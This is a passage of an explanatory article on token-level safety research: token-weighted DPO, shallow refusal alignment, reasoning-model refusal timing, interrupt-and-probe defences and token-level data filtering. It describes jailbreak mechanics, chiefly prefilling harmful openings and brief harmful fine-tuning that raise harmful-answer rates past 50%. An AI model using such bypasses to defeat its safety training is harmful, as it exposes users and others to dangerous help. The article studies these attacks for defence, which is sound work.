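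They applied both kinds of training to a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safety training. GPT-4.1 then rated the answers to harmful prompts from 1 to 10, where 10 is the least harmful.

| Type of harm | Before training | Ordinary DPO | Token-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional harm | 2.3 | 2.6 | 7.2 |
| Insults | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| Pornographic content | 3.3 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Social bias | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
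| Physical harm | 3.9 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Immoral acts | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Crime | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Privacy | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Compared with ordinary DPO, the token weights improved the scores for insults and emotional harm and worsened the score for physical harm. But the first column of the table shows that the model scored 7.5 on insults before training, so the token weights only avoided a decline that ordinary DPO had caused. On physical harm, they left the model's original score unchanged. The comparison with ordinary DPO is therefore weak evidence that token weights suit harm in wording and fail for harm in instructions.

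The test is also very small. Li and colleagues don't state the number of prompts, but most of the averages are whole tenths, which suggests about ten prompts per category. With ten prompts, changing one answer from the worst score to the best moves the average by 0.9. About 80% of the overall improvement over ordinary DPO comes from the emotional harm category. The two methods also used different values of γ (0.1 for ordinary DPO and 0.05 for the weighted version), so the weights may not be the only cause of the differences.

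The low scores for crime are more informative because they hardly depend on the comparison. Answers about crime stayed at or near the worst possible rating whether training treated all tokens alike or concentrated on those with high harm scores, so neither method stopped this model from giving harmful help.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

Standard safety training does change particular tokens far more than others, but they are not the harmful ones. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and compared models before and after safety training. At each position in an answer, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token predictions. This is the sum, over all possible tokens, of

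p × log(p / q),

where p is the token's probability after safety training and q its probability before. The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions. It was large for the first few tokens of the harmful answers and much smaller later on.

The opening words also had a strong effect on the rest of the answer. Llama 2 7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. The rate fell to 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", and to 16.4% with the shorter opening "I cannot". A model learns from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so safety training can prevent many harmful answers just by making such openings more likely. The safety-trained version began 96.1% of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

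The same shortcut makes the protection fragile. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text grew longer. Just six updates of further training on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens.

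These experiments locate the decision to refuse rather than the harm. The opening "Sure, here is" could introduce a recipe for a bomb or an omelette, and the phrase "I cannot" is no safer in itself than "I can". In the harmful answers that Qi and colleagues used, the dangerous details come later, where safety training had changed the model least. A filter that blocked "Sure" would prevent some harmful answers but give a developer little information about the harmful content that would have followed.

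One reason for the concentration is that models are rarely trained to refuse partway through an answer. People seldom write example answers that start with harmful instructions and then refuse. When a model learns from scores on its own answers, it soon refuses from the first word, so the training never tests what it would do after a harmful opening. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that the cause is more basic. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so they receive training signal from many positions, while late tokens receive it mostly from their own.

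The order of tokens may favour early positions in safety training, but changing the training examples can strengthen its effect on later ones. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models on preference pairs in stages. Its measure of how strongly training suppresses the unsafe tokens averaged 9.0 at positions 20 to 100 of unsafe answers, compared with 3.3 for ordinary DPO.

### Moving the point of commitment

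Training can also move the point at which the model decides how to respond. The model in *ShallowDefend* (2026), a defence for conversations with several turns, first writes an assessment, then a token that records its decision, and then the reply. The effect of training on its predictions spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision token and fades during the reply. Overwriting the decision could make the reply either safer or less safe. Because this was an intervention and not only a measurement, it is good evidence that the token helps determine the reply's safety. Where the model commits to a safe or harmful reply therefore depends on how developers train it, although the harmful content of a bad reply would be in the same place as before.

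In models that reason before they answer, the outcome is often predictable very early. Ri and colleagues, who could predict refusal from the activations at the first reasoning token, also tested how much the rest of the reasoning mattered. They cut eight reasoning traces per prompt at various points and generated eight final answers from each cut. If a share q of the answers after a given cut are refusals, their measure of variation is

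4q(1 − q),

which is 1 when refusal is as likely as not and 0 when the outcome never changes. After only 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2. For a single prefix, a value of 0.2 would mean that about 95% of the answers go the same way.

The reasoning often looked undecided long after the outcome was nearly settled. In about 74% of the cases where the text swung between refusing and helping, at least 95% of the answers sampled from that point had the same outcome. A reader judging from the text when the model decided would often place the decision too late. Some of this early certainty is harmless, since a model needs little reasoning to refuse a plainly dangerous request or answer a plainly innocent one.

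Other models lose a refusal at the end of their reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) uses a probe to track how strongly a model's activations point towards refusal. In reasoning models with poor safety scores, the signal drops sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Those tokens are formatting that separates the reasoning from the answer, so they have no harmful meaning. Better-aligned models show little or no drop.

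Formatting tokens can also restore a refusal. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) started models' answers with up to 2,500 tokens of harmful text. One of the models was a version of Gemma 2 9B that earlier researchers had trained to recover from harmful openings. After 500 harmful tokens, this version refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the test set, while the ordinary version almost never refused. Training on recoveries helped, but much of the protection was lost as the harmful text grew longer.

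Their own method interrupts the answer at regular intervals, for instance every 100 tokens. It then starts a separate branch, inserts the formatting tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If the model starts to refuse, the system stops the original answer. Otherwise it discards the branch and continues the original answer. Claude Sonnet 4 refused over 95% of the time after 500 harmful tokens with this check, compared with less than 25% after only 100 harmful tokens without it.

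The branches increase the number of generated tokens by up to 20%. A version that needs less compute skips the extra text and applies a linear probe to the activations at the inserted tokens. With this version, all the open models tested refused nearly 100% of the time at every length, and the success rate of several automated jailbreaks fell from over 50% to below 3%. False alarms were rare on ordinary benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

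Probes at the inserted tokens were over 99.5% accurate in validation and consistently beat probes at the last token of the answer. Harm was therefore easiest to detect at a token that is identical in every conversation and never appears in the user's text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that evidence from all the preceding text accumulates at this token because safety training has taught the model to begin refusals there. They generated the long harmful answers with a model they had trained to misbehave, and such answers are probably easier to recognise than advice that is dangerous for only one reader.

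### Removing tokens from the training data

Refusals leave the model's dangerous knowledge in place, so a jailbreak can still reach it. Developers can instead remove the relevant text before training. Most filters discard whole documents, but in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested whether removing individual tokens works better.

The researchers used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they could afford to train were too small to show dangerous abilities. They wanted to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of related subjects such as biology. In one version of the filter, the model still reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. The other version also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

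For the same reduction in medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering documents did. The researchers measured the effect as a slowdown: how many times less computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. That model scored near chance on two medical exams, and its scores outside biology and medicine were unaffected. The effect grew with model size, at least within the range tested.

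This is the strongest result for acting on single tokens, but the filter judges each one in context. Rathi and Radford point out that "virus" may belong to virology or computer security, and only the context shows which. Their classifier reads the text before and after a token, which is possible because the training documents are already complete. A streaming detector can read only the text before it. The labels also cover whole phrases where possible, so all of "insert the catheter" counts as medical, not just "catheter".

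They labelled a token as medical if at least two medical features from a sparse autoencoder responded unusually strongly, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with a weaker response. The exact boundaries did not matter much. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at finding medical tokens, and the filters built on them still worked, although less well as models grew. Random errors in the labels did much more damage.

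Medicine is also easier to target than harm. A passage about catheters is medical for any reader, but a passage about honey is harmful only for some readers, and only if it recommends the honey. This difference showed when Rathi and Radford trained the filtered models to refuse medical questions. Models trained with token removal refused these questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests more often. By contrast, earlier work on toxicity had found that models with less toxic training data were harder to align.

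The researchers suggest that a filtered model only has to separate tokens it has learned from tokens it hasn't. That works for a specialist vocabulary, but a model trained without toxic text will still have learned most of the same words from harmless sentences. In line with this explanation, filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were equally unfamiliar. A developer could therefore use the filter to make a model refuse questions about a whole field, but not to make it refuse only the dangerous questions in that field.

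Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering is poorly suited to dual-use information, where the concern is what a model does with its knowledge. For example, a medical filter would remove the tip about honey for the six-year-old's cough and the warning about babies along with the dangerous advice. The filtered models also sometimes answered health questions coherently instead of staying silent or producing nonsense. One fluently claimed that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease, which a worried reader could easily believe.
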